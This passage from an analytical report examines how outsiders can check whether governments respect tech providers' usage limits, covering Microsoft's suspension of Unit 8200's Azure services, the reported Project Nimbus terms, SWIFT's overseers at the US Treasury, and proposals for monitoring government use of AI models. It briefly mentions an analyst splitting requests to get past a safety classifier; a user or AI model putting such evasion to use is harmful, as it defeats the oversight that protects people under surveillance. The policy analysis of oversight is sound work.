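Readers would also need different numbers from those in the earlier example. Negotiated terms are common in government work, so the chance that a contract departs from public policy is much higher than 10%. If it is 50%, and a company removes its canary only half the time when it should, there is still a 34% chance that the terms have changed while the canary is up. If the company always removes it when it should, the chance is zero. Readers cannot tell these two companies apart, but an auditor with a security clearance could by comparing the statement with the signed contracts.

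## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as cloud providers to the Israeli government

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold the Israeli government a service, so their cases are closer to the AI contracts than those of AT&T, Yahoo and Apple, which were responding to government demands. The three cloud providers rent out storage and computing power in their data centers and publish rules on what customers may do with it. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced one of its rules by cutting off services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Google and Amazon had reportedly signed a contract that forbids them to do the same.

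### The first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported, using internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the data showed heavy use of AI translation and that several subscriptions to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, were tied to Unit 8200, an intelligence unit whose work resembles the NSA's. The AP also reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and texts gathered through mass surveillance, then checked the results against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes.

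After employees and members of the public complained, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service.

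Microsoft acknowledged that it usually cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it had no view of the ministry's work on the government cloud that other companies supply. The surveillance that journalists exposed three months after that statement was on Azure, in Microsoft's own European data centers, although a reader of the statement might have guessed that any misuse was happening on customers' servers or the other companies' cloud.

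### Millions of phone calls on Azure

On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation of Unit 8200. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025) reports that Microsoft had built the unit a customized version of Azure, which the unit was using to store recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The storage began in 2022, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). The Israeli military reportedly used the recordings to choose bombing targets, and to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them afterwards. Microsoft replied that it had not known about this use, according to Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians*.

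On August 15 Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and that the new allegations were more precise than the earlier ones. Protests continued, and later that month several protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

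On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of *The Guardian*'s reporting. It had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. GeekWire identified the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft continued to sell the ministry other products and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

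### Why the second review found more

The May announcement was mainly about whether the military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people. Only the military could answer that with any confidence, because only it knows which intelligence led to which airstrike. The August review, by contrast, examined whether one unit was storing intercepted calls in bulk on Azure, and a cloud company's own records contain evidence about that.

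The reviewers also had better leads the second time. *The Guardian* had named a unit, a product and the countries where the data was stored, so the reviewers knew which accounts to examine. Smith thanked the newspaper and wrote that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

That explanation is incomplete, because the AP had already connected Unit 8200 with Azure, AI translation and mass surveillance three months before Microsoft announced that it had found nothing. The first reviewers could have started from those subscriptions and asked what a signals intelligence unit was doing with so much translation. Microsoft has not said whether they did.

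The first review also relied heavily on interviews, which work only if the people who know the answer are willing and legally able to give it. Later reports about Microsoft's Israeli office suggest that some of them may have been unwilling or legally unable to do so.

### What a cloud provider can learn without opening files

Microsoft says that neither it nor Covington looked at the ministry's content during the second investigation. They examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Smith cited evidence from these records of the ministry's storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

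A cloud company collects such records because it charges by use. It needs to know how much data each subscription stored, in which region, and how often the customer used each service. It can bill for all of this without knowing what the files contain.

Outsiders can learn a lot from these figures. *The Guardian* reported that the recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center. Microsoft has not published its own number, but the reported one is large enough for a rough calculation to be useful. At 64 kilobits per second, the traditional rate for digital telephone audio, an hour of speech takes up about 29 megabytes, so 8,000 terabytes would hold about 280 million hours. A spy agency that recorded an hour of calls a day from each of 10,000 suspects would need more than 75 years to collect that much.

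The same space could also hold about 3.6 million hours of drone video, so storage figures alone prove little about mass surveillance of phone calls. If the same subscriptions also made heavy use of transcription and Arabic translation, recorded speech would be a much more likely explanation than video. Emails could also help, because Microsoft's engineers almost certainly discussed what the customer wanted when they built a customized system.

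Microsoft could not tell from its business records whose calls the unit had stored, why it had recorded them or what officers did with them. Intelligence sources said the military used the calls to prepare airstrikes during the Gaza offensive, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. Microsoft could not confirm or refute that from its billing data. A more careful customer could have revealed even less, for example by running its own transcription software on rented machines, because Microsoft would then have seen only that the machines were busy.

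An AI provider could collect similar totals. If the analyst in the earlier example split her search into small requests to get past a classifier, a monthly usage report would still show hundreds of requests of similar length from one account. But this works only if the provider receives the report, and Anthropic could not read even the risk scores that its own monitor produced on government systems.

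There is a good argument for Microsoft's refusal to open files. Hospitals, banks and other governments keep their records on Azure, and many would leave if a newspaper article were enough for the company to start reading them. As a partial substitute for reading the files, Microsoft told the ministry which services it was disabling and gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that they had used those services within the terms. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer, but the services stayed off.

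A provider can use the same procedure for an AI model if its contract allows suspension on reasonable suspicion. The customer then has to explain itself to get the service back, and the provider never has to read a secret prompt. The Pentagon would probably object to giving a vendor that power.

### The data leaves Europe

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. *The Guardian* reported that the unit took them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

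In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, filed a complaint about this transfer with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission is Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) describes the evidence, which included images of Microsoft's internal systems from whistleblowers. According to the complaint, the images show that Microsoft greatly raised the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can move at once. The transfer allegedly began on August 7, the day after the article appeared and eight days before Microsoft opened its second review.

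The council accused Microsoft of helping to remove evidence before investigating. Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that this customer chose to make the transfer and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. The last point is fair within limits, since Microsoft was never going to open the recordings and still had its billing records. But the transfer put the recordings beyond the reach of European regulators, who might have had the power to examine them. If the council is right about the quotas, Microsoft could have slowed the transfer by not changing them.

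Microsoft also said that its investigation had led the customer to store the data with another provider. But the customer moved its data in August, and Microsoft did not disable anything until late September, so the newspaper article seems a more likely cause.

The whistleblowers offered to answer the regulator's questions, which made this a more promising channel than the ones available to AT&T's technicians. A data protection authority can demand further records from the company and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion for Microsoft. In December 2025 the commission said it was assessing the complaint. It does not appear to have announced a decision since.

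### Conflicting loyalties at Microsoft Israel

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli office, was leaving after four years. Several weeks earlier, investigators from headquarters had come to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defense ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. They summoned Haimovich because of a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department also left, and Microsoft temporarily put Microsoft France in charge of the office. Globes relied partly on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

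People familiar with the internal investigation said it had examined how employees in Tel Aviv were torn between their duties to the company and their support for the Israeli military after the October 7 attack, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

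A company has good reasons to hire such people. They understand the customer and may already have the clearance the work requires. But headquarters also depends on them to report a breach, and they may regard the customer's work as a matter of national survival.

Security clearances can keep headquarters from learning how a customer uses its services, even when everyone is honest. An Israeli employee with an Israeli clearance may learn what a project is for and be legally unable to tell a manager in the United States. If a lawyer from headquarters asks whether the customer is keeping to the terms, the employee can truthfully say only that he cannot discuss it, and the lawyer may not notice what he has left out. In June 2026 Microsoft said it was reviewing how it manages clearances in certain countries outside the United States and would make sure employees understood the rules. It did not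 say whether clearances had kept information from either review.

AI companies that put cleared staff on classified deployments face a similar difficulty. OpenAI relies on such staff to tell it how the Pentagon uses its models. The government grants and can revoke their clearances, so it has some power over the careers of the people who are supposed to check on it.

### Microsoft's final summary

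The company ended its public account of the affair in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It said that Covington had completed its work and that the findings announced in September had not changed. It also promised improvements in five areas:

- review of national security work before signing a contract
- oversight of employees' security clearances outside the United States
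- periodic reviews of how its policies apply as projects and political conditions change
- guidance for employees on acceptable use
- ways for employees to raise concerns

Microsoft has added a section called Trusted Technology Review to its internal reporting portal. Any employee can use it, anonymously or by name, to report a practice that they think breaks the company's policies on developing or deploying its technology. The group that runs the portal follows up on reports and can pass them to other teams. Microsoft's rules against retaliation apply.

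This lets an employee report a use that is legal but breaks the company's own rules, which most whistleblower laws do not cover. It would have suited an engineer who noticed Unit 8200's storage bill and wondered what the storage was for. It is less useful if senior managers already know about the problem and have accepted it. An employee with an Israeli clearance might also break Israeli law by describing a secret project to colleagues in the United States.

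Microsoft did not publish Covington's report or recommendations. In its summary, it did not name the unit, list the services it had disabled, give a figure for the storage or specify which elements of *The Guardian*'s reporting it had confirmed. It mentioned the first review but did not disclose that Microsoft had cleared the ministry at the time, or explain why that conclusion was wrong. It also left out the departures from the Israeli office and the dispute over storage quotas.

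Microsoft also never stated outright that the ministry had broken its terms. It wrote that it had found supporting evidence and disabled services. It said only one thing about what happened to the recordings, which was that, according to press reports, the ministry "apparently planned" to move them to a competitor. Six months earlier, Microsoft had told The Irish Times that the customer had already moved its data.

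Some of this silence probably protects the customer's confidentiality. Lawyers directed both of Microsoft's internal reviews, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings privileged, or legally protected from disclosure. Outsiders can be confident that Microsoft suspended services and fairly confident about why, but they have no good way to judge whether it found every breach. Globes reports that headquarters went on to investigate other military units, but Microsoft has published nothing about them. In December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal that would have required the company to assess how well its human rights checks work.

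### Project Nimbus

Microsoft competed for the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus, but Israel awarded it to Google and Amazon in 2021. The contract is worth $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years. It covers government agencies, the security services and military units, and the two companies built data centers in Israel for it.

In October 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, The Wire's republication of the +972 article, describes a contract whose drafters anticipated how a provider might try to enforce its rules and set out to prevent it.

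The contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their standard terms or the companies later change their policies. A company that cut off a government body would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to the finance ministry's analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The government may also put any data it wants on the cloud. A government memo from several months after the signing noted that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract's.

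Israeli officials feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to stop serving a particular customer, such as the army. The clause is sensible from their side, because a state that moves its records and military systems onto rented computers depends on the company that owns them. Few governments would accept that a foreign company's board could switch those systems off during a war. Emil Michael made much the same argument about Anthropic. But a provider that accepts such a clause can no longer honestly tell the public that it enforces its usage policy on that customer.

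Google has repeatedly said that the Israeli ministries using its cloud "agree to comply with our terms of service and acceptable use policy". Google's policy and Amazon's both prohibit using their clouds to violate other people's legal rights or cause "serious harm". But The Intercept reported in 2024 that an "adjusted" set of policies governs the Nimbus contract. It also cited an email in which a Google lawyer warned that winning the contract would mean accepting non-negotiable terms favorable to the government.

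Google has also denied that it aims this work at secret military projects involving arms or spying, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. That denial describes what Google thinks the contract is for, while the leaked terms cover what Israel is allowed to do and reportedly let it upload whatever it likes. Both statements can be true, but a reader who relied on Google's would misunderstand the limits.

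### Payments in place of a warning

The second unusual term concerned gag orders. Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order Google or Amazon to hand over Israel's data, perhaps for an investigation of human rights abuses, and forbid the company to tell Israel. The contract reportedly requires the companies to reveal such an order with a coded payment called "special compensation".

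A company that handed over data under a gag order would take the dialing code of the country concerned, add zeros to make a four-digit number, and pay Israel that many shekels within 24 hours.

| Country that received the data | Dialing code | Payment to Israel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1 | 1,000 shekels |
| Italy | +39 | 3,900 shekels |
| Ireland | +353 | 3,530 shekels |
| Any country the company may not identify, even in code | none | 100,000 shekels (about $30,000) |

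The Irish example comes from Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*. The last row is the fallback for when the company thinks a gag order is so strict that even using the code would violate it. Israel would then learn that someone had obtained its data, but not who.

The code resembles a warrant canary, except that the company actively informs one customer, so it cannot argue that it merely stopped speaking. Former US prosecutors told *The Guardian* that the payments could violate a company's duty to keep an order secret, and one doubted that a court would be sympathetic. Other experts thought the mechanism might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials noted that the demand "might collide" with US law, and that a company would then have to break either the contract or the law.

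Google called it "false" to imply that it had taken part in illegal activity and said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". Amazon said it has no processes for getting around its confidentiality duties. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever made a coded payment, and Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's finance ministry said it would not disclose commercial terms but confirmed that "stringent contractual obligations" bind both companies. It called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law baseless.

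These denials do not rule out the reported clause. A company could sign it, never receive a relevant order, and truthfully say that it has never broken a gag order. It could also have privately decided to breach the contract if obeying a court ever required it.

No regulator or legislature appears to have acted on the leaked Nimbus terms. A court or prosecutor would be best placed to do so, because the payments would leave a trail. Nobody has an obvious reason to look for them unless there is a gag order. An American prosecutor who had obtained Israeli data from Amazon under such an order could request records of the company's payments to Israel over the following 24 hours and look for one of exactly 1,000 shekels.

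### Amazon and the 3.5 million photographs

In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli army department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The photographs came from a database the department keeps. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, soldiers had routinely photographed people at checkpoints, including Palestinians displaced by airstrikes. The military reportedly wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, to find hostages and identify suspected militants.

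Amazon replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* reports that the department had told Amazon it intended to use Rekognition for facial recognition. If so, Amazon could have known about the project without inspecting any files. Its statement could still be accurate if it couldn't see what the department actually ran.

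Microsoft's experience is another reason to treat Amazon's answer cautiously. Like Amazon, Microsoft could not see its customer's content, but it found evidence in its billing records once it had a reason to look. Amazon also charges for its services, so it should have comparable records of how much data the military stores and how many images it analyzes. But Amazon has little reason to look, because under the reported contract it would have to pay a penalty for cutting the customer off, even if the customer had breached its terms.

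### The two arrangements compared

| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon under Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Public terms | No mass surveillance of civilians | No violating others' legal rights or causing "serious harm" |
| Terms in force | The standard terms, according to Microsoft | A contract that overrides the standard terms |
| Power to suspend the customer | Yes, and Microsoft used it in September 2025 | None without legal action and heavy penalties |
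| What the provider can see | Its own business records | Amazon says it has no view of customers' workloads |
| Where the data was | The Netherlands and Ireland | Mainly Israel |
| How outsiders learned of the use | Leaks and journalists' sources, then Microsoft's partial confirmation | Leaks and journalists' sources |

Microsoft could enforce its limit but did not learn of the breach until journalists reported it. Google and Amazon had reportedly given up the power to enforce their limits, so better information would have made little practical difference. Outsiders could not have told the two situations apart by reading the companies' policies, which are similar. The finance ministry's leaked papers revealed the difference in the contracts.

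Because Unit 8200's recordings were stored in the EU, an Irish group could complain to a regulator with real powers. Israel wanted the Nimbus data centers on its own soil partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

Microsoft lost business by enforcing its limits, and doing so may not have reduced the surveillance. Amazon and Google had reportedly beaten Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. By May 2026 Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes, which left Microsoft supplying mostly simple products such as office software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. A government that dislikes one provider's limits can usually find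 another provider, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic.

An outsider checking whether a limit is real could therefore start by asking whether the provider has the right to suspend the customer for breaking its published terms, since answering doesn't require revealing operational secrets. Microsoft showed that it had this right by suspending a customer. When Google was asked a similar question about Nimbus, it replied that "nothing has changed". Five years after signing that contract, Google reportedly accepted Pentagon terms that give it no veto either.

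## SWIFT and the US Treasury: overseers who could block a search

None of the three cloud companies says it could watch its government customer at work, but SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, does so at the US Treasury. Its representatives work inside the Treasury, review every search that counterterrorism analysts run on SWIFT's data, and can block any they think improper.

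SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) runs the network over which banks send each other payment instructions. It does not hold or move money itself. A typical message gives the names and accounts of the sender and the recipient, the amount and the date. Anyone who can read these messages can follow the funds of terrorist groups and of everyone else.

The Treasury obtained SWIFT's data by legal order, so it was not a customer in the ordinary sense. But it used the data for years under a stated limit that allowed searches only to investigate terrorism and its financing. Outsiders had the same trouble checking that limit as they have checking an AI company's.

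### From secret subpoenas to an agreement

Soon after September 11, 2001, the Treasury began using administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval, to demand large volumes of messages from SWIFT. SWIFT kept identical copies of its records on servers in Europe and the United States, so an order served in America could cover records of a payment from Madrid to Milan. *The New York Times* later reported that SWIFT's executives had grown uneasy and in 2003 considered pulling out. American officials persuaded them to continue by promising tighter controls, including the right for SWIFT's representatives to sit alongside the analysts and block searches.

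*The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* revealed the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program to the public on June 23, 2006. The central banks that supervise SWIFT had known about it for years and kept quiet. That September Belgium's data protection commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law, and in November a committee of the EU's national data protection authorities reached a similar conclusion under European law. SWIFT answered that it had to obey valid American subpoenas and had negotiated strong protections. In December 2008 the Belgian commission closed a second, longer inquiry in SWIFT's favor.

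Meanwhile, the Treasury had given the EU written commitments on how it would handle the data. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French counterterrorism judge, inspected the program and reported in 2008 and 2010 that the Treasury was keeping those commitments, according to the European Commission's *Commission report on the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2011).

Europe's bargaining position improved on January 1, 2010, when SWIFT reorganized its network and stopped copying messages within Europe to its American server. The Treasury now needed the EU's cooperation to get those messages. In February, about ten weeks after gaining a veto over such agreements, the European Parliament rejected an interim deal. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German member, called for talks on the "minimum legal protection" that Europeans should have, according to *SWIFT data transfers*, a statement from the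 parliament's Greens/EFA group. Under the renegotiated deal, Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each request for data, and the EU could appoint its own overseer. Parliament accepted the deal in July, and it took effect on August 1, 2010. The text is public, so outsiders can learn far more about its terms than about those of any of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

### From a request to a result

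Suppose an analyst has a suspected financier's name from an intelligence report and wants to see his payments. Her search depends on several checks, some made before it and some after.

1. About once a month the Treasury asks SWIFT for certain types of message from certain regions. Europol receives a copy with supporting papers and checks that the request is as narrow as possible. SWIFT may not send the data until Europol approves.
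2. The data goes into a database at the Treasury that has no connection to any other system.
3. The analyst must enter the evidence that links her suspect to terrorism, or the software will not run the search. The query log records her name, the time, the search terms and her reason. The software also aborts any search that might return more than 10,000 results.
4. Overseers from SWIFT and the EU, who hold US security clearances, review the search as she makes it or afterwards from the log. They can ask her for more evidence or block the search. The Treasury does not pass on any result until they have finished.
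5. Outside auditors hired by SWIFT test the system's security, examine the logs, and report to SWIFT every three months.
6. Every few years a European team visits Europol and the Treasury and publishes a joint review.

The agreement also forbids data mining and automated profiling. The analyst has to start from a particular suspect and cannot use software to find people whose payments look suspicious.

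### Numbers from a secret program

The first joint review counted 27,006 searches in six months, or about 4,500 a month. The average fell to 1,590 a month over the next 20 months, according to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012). The most recent figures come from the sixth review, the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021. The two sides planned another for early 2024, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

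| December 2018 to November 2021 | Number | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 29,807 | 100% |
| Searches the overseers queried | 697 | 2.3% |
| Searches stopped as the analyst made them | 22 | 0.07% |
| Searches blocked afterwards, from the logs | 92 | 0.31% |

The Treasury said that the overseers had picked most of the 697 for routine auditing, not because anything looked wrong. It also explained why they stopped or blocked the 114 searches. In 51% of these, the search terms were too broad or the analyst had made a mistake, such as misspelling a suspect's name or swapping two digits of an account number. In the other 49% (about 56 searches), the person was too far removed from terrorism.

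In four out of five cases the overseers acted after the search had run, so the analyst may already have seen the results. The European reviewers did not think this mattered much. They wrote in 2011 that the power to stop the Treasury from passing on results was more important than the power to stop a search, because only passing them on could affect the person concerned. The overseers preferred to work from the logs, which gave them more time to think. But people whose payments an analyst had read by mistake might still see that as an invasion of their privacy.

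The figures are also incomplete. The agreement calls for a count of the messages accessed, but the Treasury gives the number of searches instead. One search can return thousands of messages or none. The Treasury has never published the volume of data it receives, arguing that terrorists could combine the total with other information to work out which regions and message types to avoid. The 2011 reviewers accepted the need for secrecy but pointed out that without the total, nobody could judge whether the number of searches was proportionate.

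Even so, the Treasury let the Commission publish how often overseers had questioned and blocked searches in a classified counterterrorism program. An AI provider could cite this as a precedent when asking the Pentagon for permission to publish similar counts.

### What a blocking rate of 0.38% can show

The overseers blocked 114 searches, so their power was real. In 56 of those cases they found the link to terrorism too weak, which shows that they judged the analysts' reasons as well as correcting spelling.

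The rate cannot show how many improper searches got through, because it depends on both how often analysts made them and how often the overseers caught them. If analysts made 120 improper searches and the overseers caught 95% of them, 114 would be blocked. If analysts made 1,140 and the overseers caught 10%, 114 would also be blocked. The published table would be the same in both cases, even though the program would be well run in the first and badly supervised in the second.

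A low rate of blocked searches may also reflect earlier screening, because a request rejected before it becomes a search does not count as a blocked search. European governments and Europol asked the Treasury for 508 searches in the same period. According to the Treasury's written answers, it could not process 44 of these requests, or nearly 9%, because they lacked a sufficient link to terrorism. The main text of the same report says that the Treasury answered all 508 and does not explain the difference.

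A supervisor could estimate how many improper searches the overseers miss by planting 50 test searches with plausible but inadequate reasons. If the overseers caught 45, they would probably be catching about 90% of real improper searches too, and 114 blocks would suggest roughly 127 in all. The sixth review does not mention any such test.

The European team did not check the log files in 2012. For the 2022 report, it randomly selected 20 of the 29,807 searches, checked them itself and found no breaches. The Treasury withheld some details of those searches because of continuing investigations, and a sample of 20 is too small to find a rare problem.

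At 828 searches a month, the overseers had time to review each one properly. That is about 40 searches per working day, so one person could have reviewed them all and spent 12 minutes on each. In the first six months of the agreement, when the analysts ran more than 200 searches a day, one person would have had just over two minutes for each.

### Europol's approvals

Europol has never found that a Treasury request for data broke the agreement's rules. It approved all 21 requests in the second review period and all 33 in the sixth, when it took two days on average. The first independent inspection suggested that Europol could not tell whether requests followed the rules, although the Treasury's requests may all have done so.

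Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of national data protection officials, inspected the agency's work in November 2010 and reported in March 2011. It found the written requests nearly identical and too abstract to check against the agreement. Europol had relied partly on what American officials told certain staff members on condition that they took no notes, so later inspectors had no record to check the decision against. The 2011 joint review was more favorable and found that the procedures were in place, but it agreed that the Treasury should put more in writing.

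The Treasury did so. Its supporting papers grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, and the requests in the sixth review period averaged 136 pages. It also narrowed what it asked for, and by 2021 was extracting only 17% of SWIFT's message types. More pages do not always make a request more specific, however. One lesson from the EU data protection supervisor's 2019 inspection of Europol was that changes from one month's request to the next still needed to be more visible.

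Europol also has an interest in approving requests, because rejecting one would cut off leads that it uses in European terrorism investigations. Almost half of the program's leads go to Europol. The defense of this arrangement is that a police agency understands terrorist threats better than a privacy regulator does, and that Europol's data protection officer advises on each request. In 2012 the officer confirmed that Europol had never approved a request against his advice. But the 2012 reviewers deferred too much to this expertise. They wrote that neither they nor any other monitoring body should replace Europol's decision with "their own less informed judgement", which left nobody outside the agency willing to say that it had decided wrongly.

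### The auditor's ties and the overseers' silence

SWIFT's original auditor was Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that earned much of its revenue from US defense and intelligence agencies. In 2006 the American Civil Liberties Union and Privacy International objected that a company so close to the government could not be an independent check on the government. Their case looked stronger a few months later, when Mike McConnell, a senior executive at the firm and a former NSA director, became director of national intelligence.

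The reply was that SWIFT, not the government, had hired the firm and received its reports. Few auditors without government business would have had staff with the necessary clearances. Both points are fair, but the firm still had a conflict of interest, because a firm that embarrassed the Treasury could expect to lose contracts with other agencies. The European Commission's 2022 report does not name the current auditor, so its readers cannot check for similar ties.

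That report also describes a mistake Treasury staff made while an auditor was watching. During a move to new storage, they accidentally saved a batch of raw data from 2015 that they should have deleted after five years. The Treasury, not the auditor, reported the problem in September 2020. Analysts could not search the leftover data, and the auditors watched the staff delete it a week later. The mistake probably did no harm, but an auditor who sees a procedure may not understand everything it does.

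The EU's overseer is a more independent check, though the US government also has some control over this job. The Treasury must agree to the appointment, and the overseer needs a US security clearance. In 2012 the European Commission acknowledged that the first permanent overseer could not see some data because of limits on his clearance. It said the other overseers made up for this, and a deputy with the highest clearance joined him that year.

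Overseers can report to the Commission but cannot tell the public what they have seen. The 2022 report confirms that the EU's overseer has questioned and blocked searches, but readers cannot tell whether it does so more or less often than SWIFT's overseers, because the Treasury counts a search queried by any overseer as queried by all of them. The visiting reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties, read some papers only at the Treasury, and let it check their report for secrets before publication. They say that these restrictions did not hamper them.

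Secrecy can also defeat a second layer of oversight. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was examining Europol's refusal to release one of the Joint Supervisory Body's inspection reports. The US Treasury would not let her read the report, and she had to close the case.

### Claims that the NSA had another way in

In September 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents claimed that the NSA had tapped SWIFT's data directly. Cecilia Malmström, the European commissioner responsible for the agreement, told Parliament that this would be a breach if true, and that she was "not satisfied with the answers" from Washington (Finextra, *US stonewalling on NSA/Swift snooping allegations*). On October 23, Parliament voted to call for the agreement's suspension (Maguire, 2013, *Suspend EU-US Bank Data Transfer Say MEPs, Response To NSA Snooping*). Albrecht said the revelations "make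 a mockery" of the agreement (Greens/EFA, *NSA/SWIFT scandal*).

The resolution was not binding. Parliament could refuse a new agreement but needed the Commission to suspend one already in force. The Commission ended its inquiry in November after receiving written assurances from the US government, and the data transfers continued.

The main text of the European Commission's 2022 report says that no US department or agency has collected payment messages from SWIFT in the EU except as the agreement allows. The Treasury's written answer, in an annex, gives that assurance only for the Treasury itself. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the Treasury's assurance would be true even if the press reports about the NSA were too. The Commission's wording covers messages collected "from the Designated Provider in the European Union", meaning SWIFT, and a government lawyer could argue that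 it does not cover messages intercepted on a cable or at a bank.

None of this proves that the NSA took the data. But the overseers could not have determined whether it did, because they could see only the searches in one Treasury database. An overseer for a single AI model would have the same problem if an agency did its questionable work on another company's model.

### Could overseers watch an AI model?

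Europeans won these controls under unusual conditions. SWIFT was based outside the United States and could move European messages beyond the reach of an American subpoena. The people whose privacy was at risk had a parliament that could refuse the deal, and once did. The Treasury received the data in bulk, but analysts could read it only through separate searches, each with a stated reason.

The first condition does not hold for the Pentagon's AI contracts, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American companies. It holds when a European or British agency uses an American model, as the British Ministry of Defence does with Anthropic's. But the European Parliament was defending its own voters against a foreign government. The US government has no strong reason to demand that a British ministry protect British citizens.

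No legislature votes on individual AI contracts. Congress could require overseers by statute or refuse to fund classified deployments without them, which would give it leverage similar to the European Parliament's in 2010. But many members would be reluctant to use that leverage against their own military.

The third condition is partly met. Each request to a model is a separate event that a system can log, and software could require the user to enter a reason first. But there may be too many requests for people to review them all. If a model received a million requests a day and each took 12 minutes to review, review would require 25,000 overseers. If a classifier passed only one request in a thousand to a human, 25 overseers would be enough, but they would never see an improper request that the classifier missed. OpenAI's cleared staff may work roughly this way.

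The content of the requests is a harder problem. Counting searches is meaningful under the SWIFT agreement because the agreement bans data mining, so each search concerns a particular suspect. Agencies want AI models largely for the work that this ban rules out. With one short request, the analyst in the earlier example could have a model read the movements of ten thousand people and pick out the unusual ones. An overseer would need to know how many people's records the model had opened, and a cap like the Treasury's 10,000-result limit would have to apply to people instead of requests.

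This suggests that overseers should monitor access to the sensitive data rather than every conversation with the model. An agency could keep purchased phone locations in a separate database that the model can reach only through logged queries, each with a stated reason. If analysts made 200 such queries a day, the workload would be about the same as the Treasury program's in its first six months, when a handful of overseers reviewed everything. The agency's overseers could review the logs the same day, before anyone passed on the results, so they would not interrupt an urgent operation.

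Delayed review is much less useful for weapons. The Treasury can hold back a search result overnight while an overseer reviews it, and usually nothing irreversible happens. When a model selects a target for an armed drone, the strike may follow within seconds, so an overseer who reads the log the next morning can only record a mistake after it has happened.

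## Flock Safety and Paragon: records of what government users did

The Treasury's query log stays inside the Treasury, and only people with security clearances can read it. American police create a similar log when they search the network of Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers. In 2025 reporters and researchers obtained millions of entries from that log through public-records requests. Paragon, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, also built a log into its product. Italy's intelligence agencies kept their logs secret, so people who suspected the agencies of spying on them had to look for evidence on their own phones.

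### Flock's query log

A Flock camera photographs every passing car. Software reads the plate, make and color from the picture and stores them in a central database with the time and place. An officer can search for a plate number, or for any red pickup truck that passed a certain corner on Tuesday. By August 2026 Flock had contracts with more than 7,000 organizations and a network of about 120,000 cameras, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

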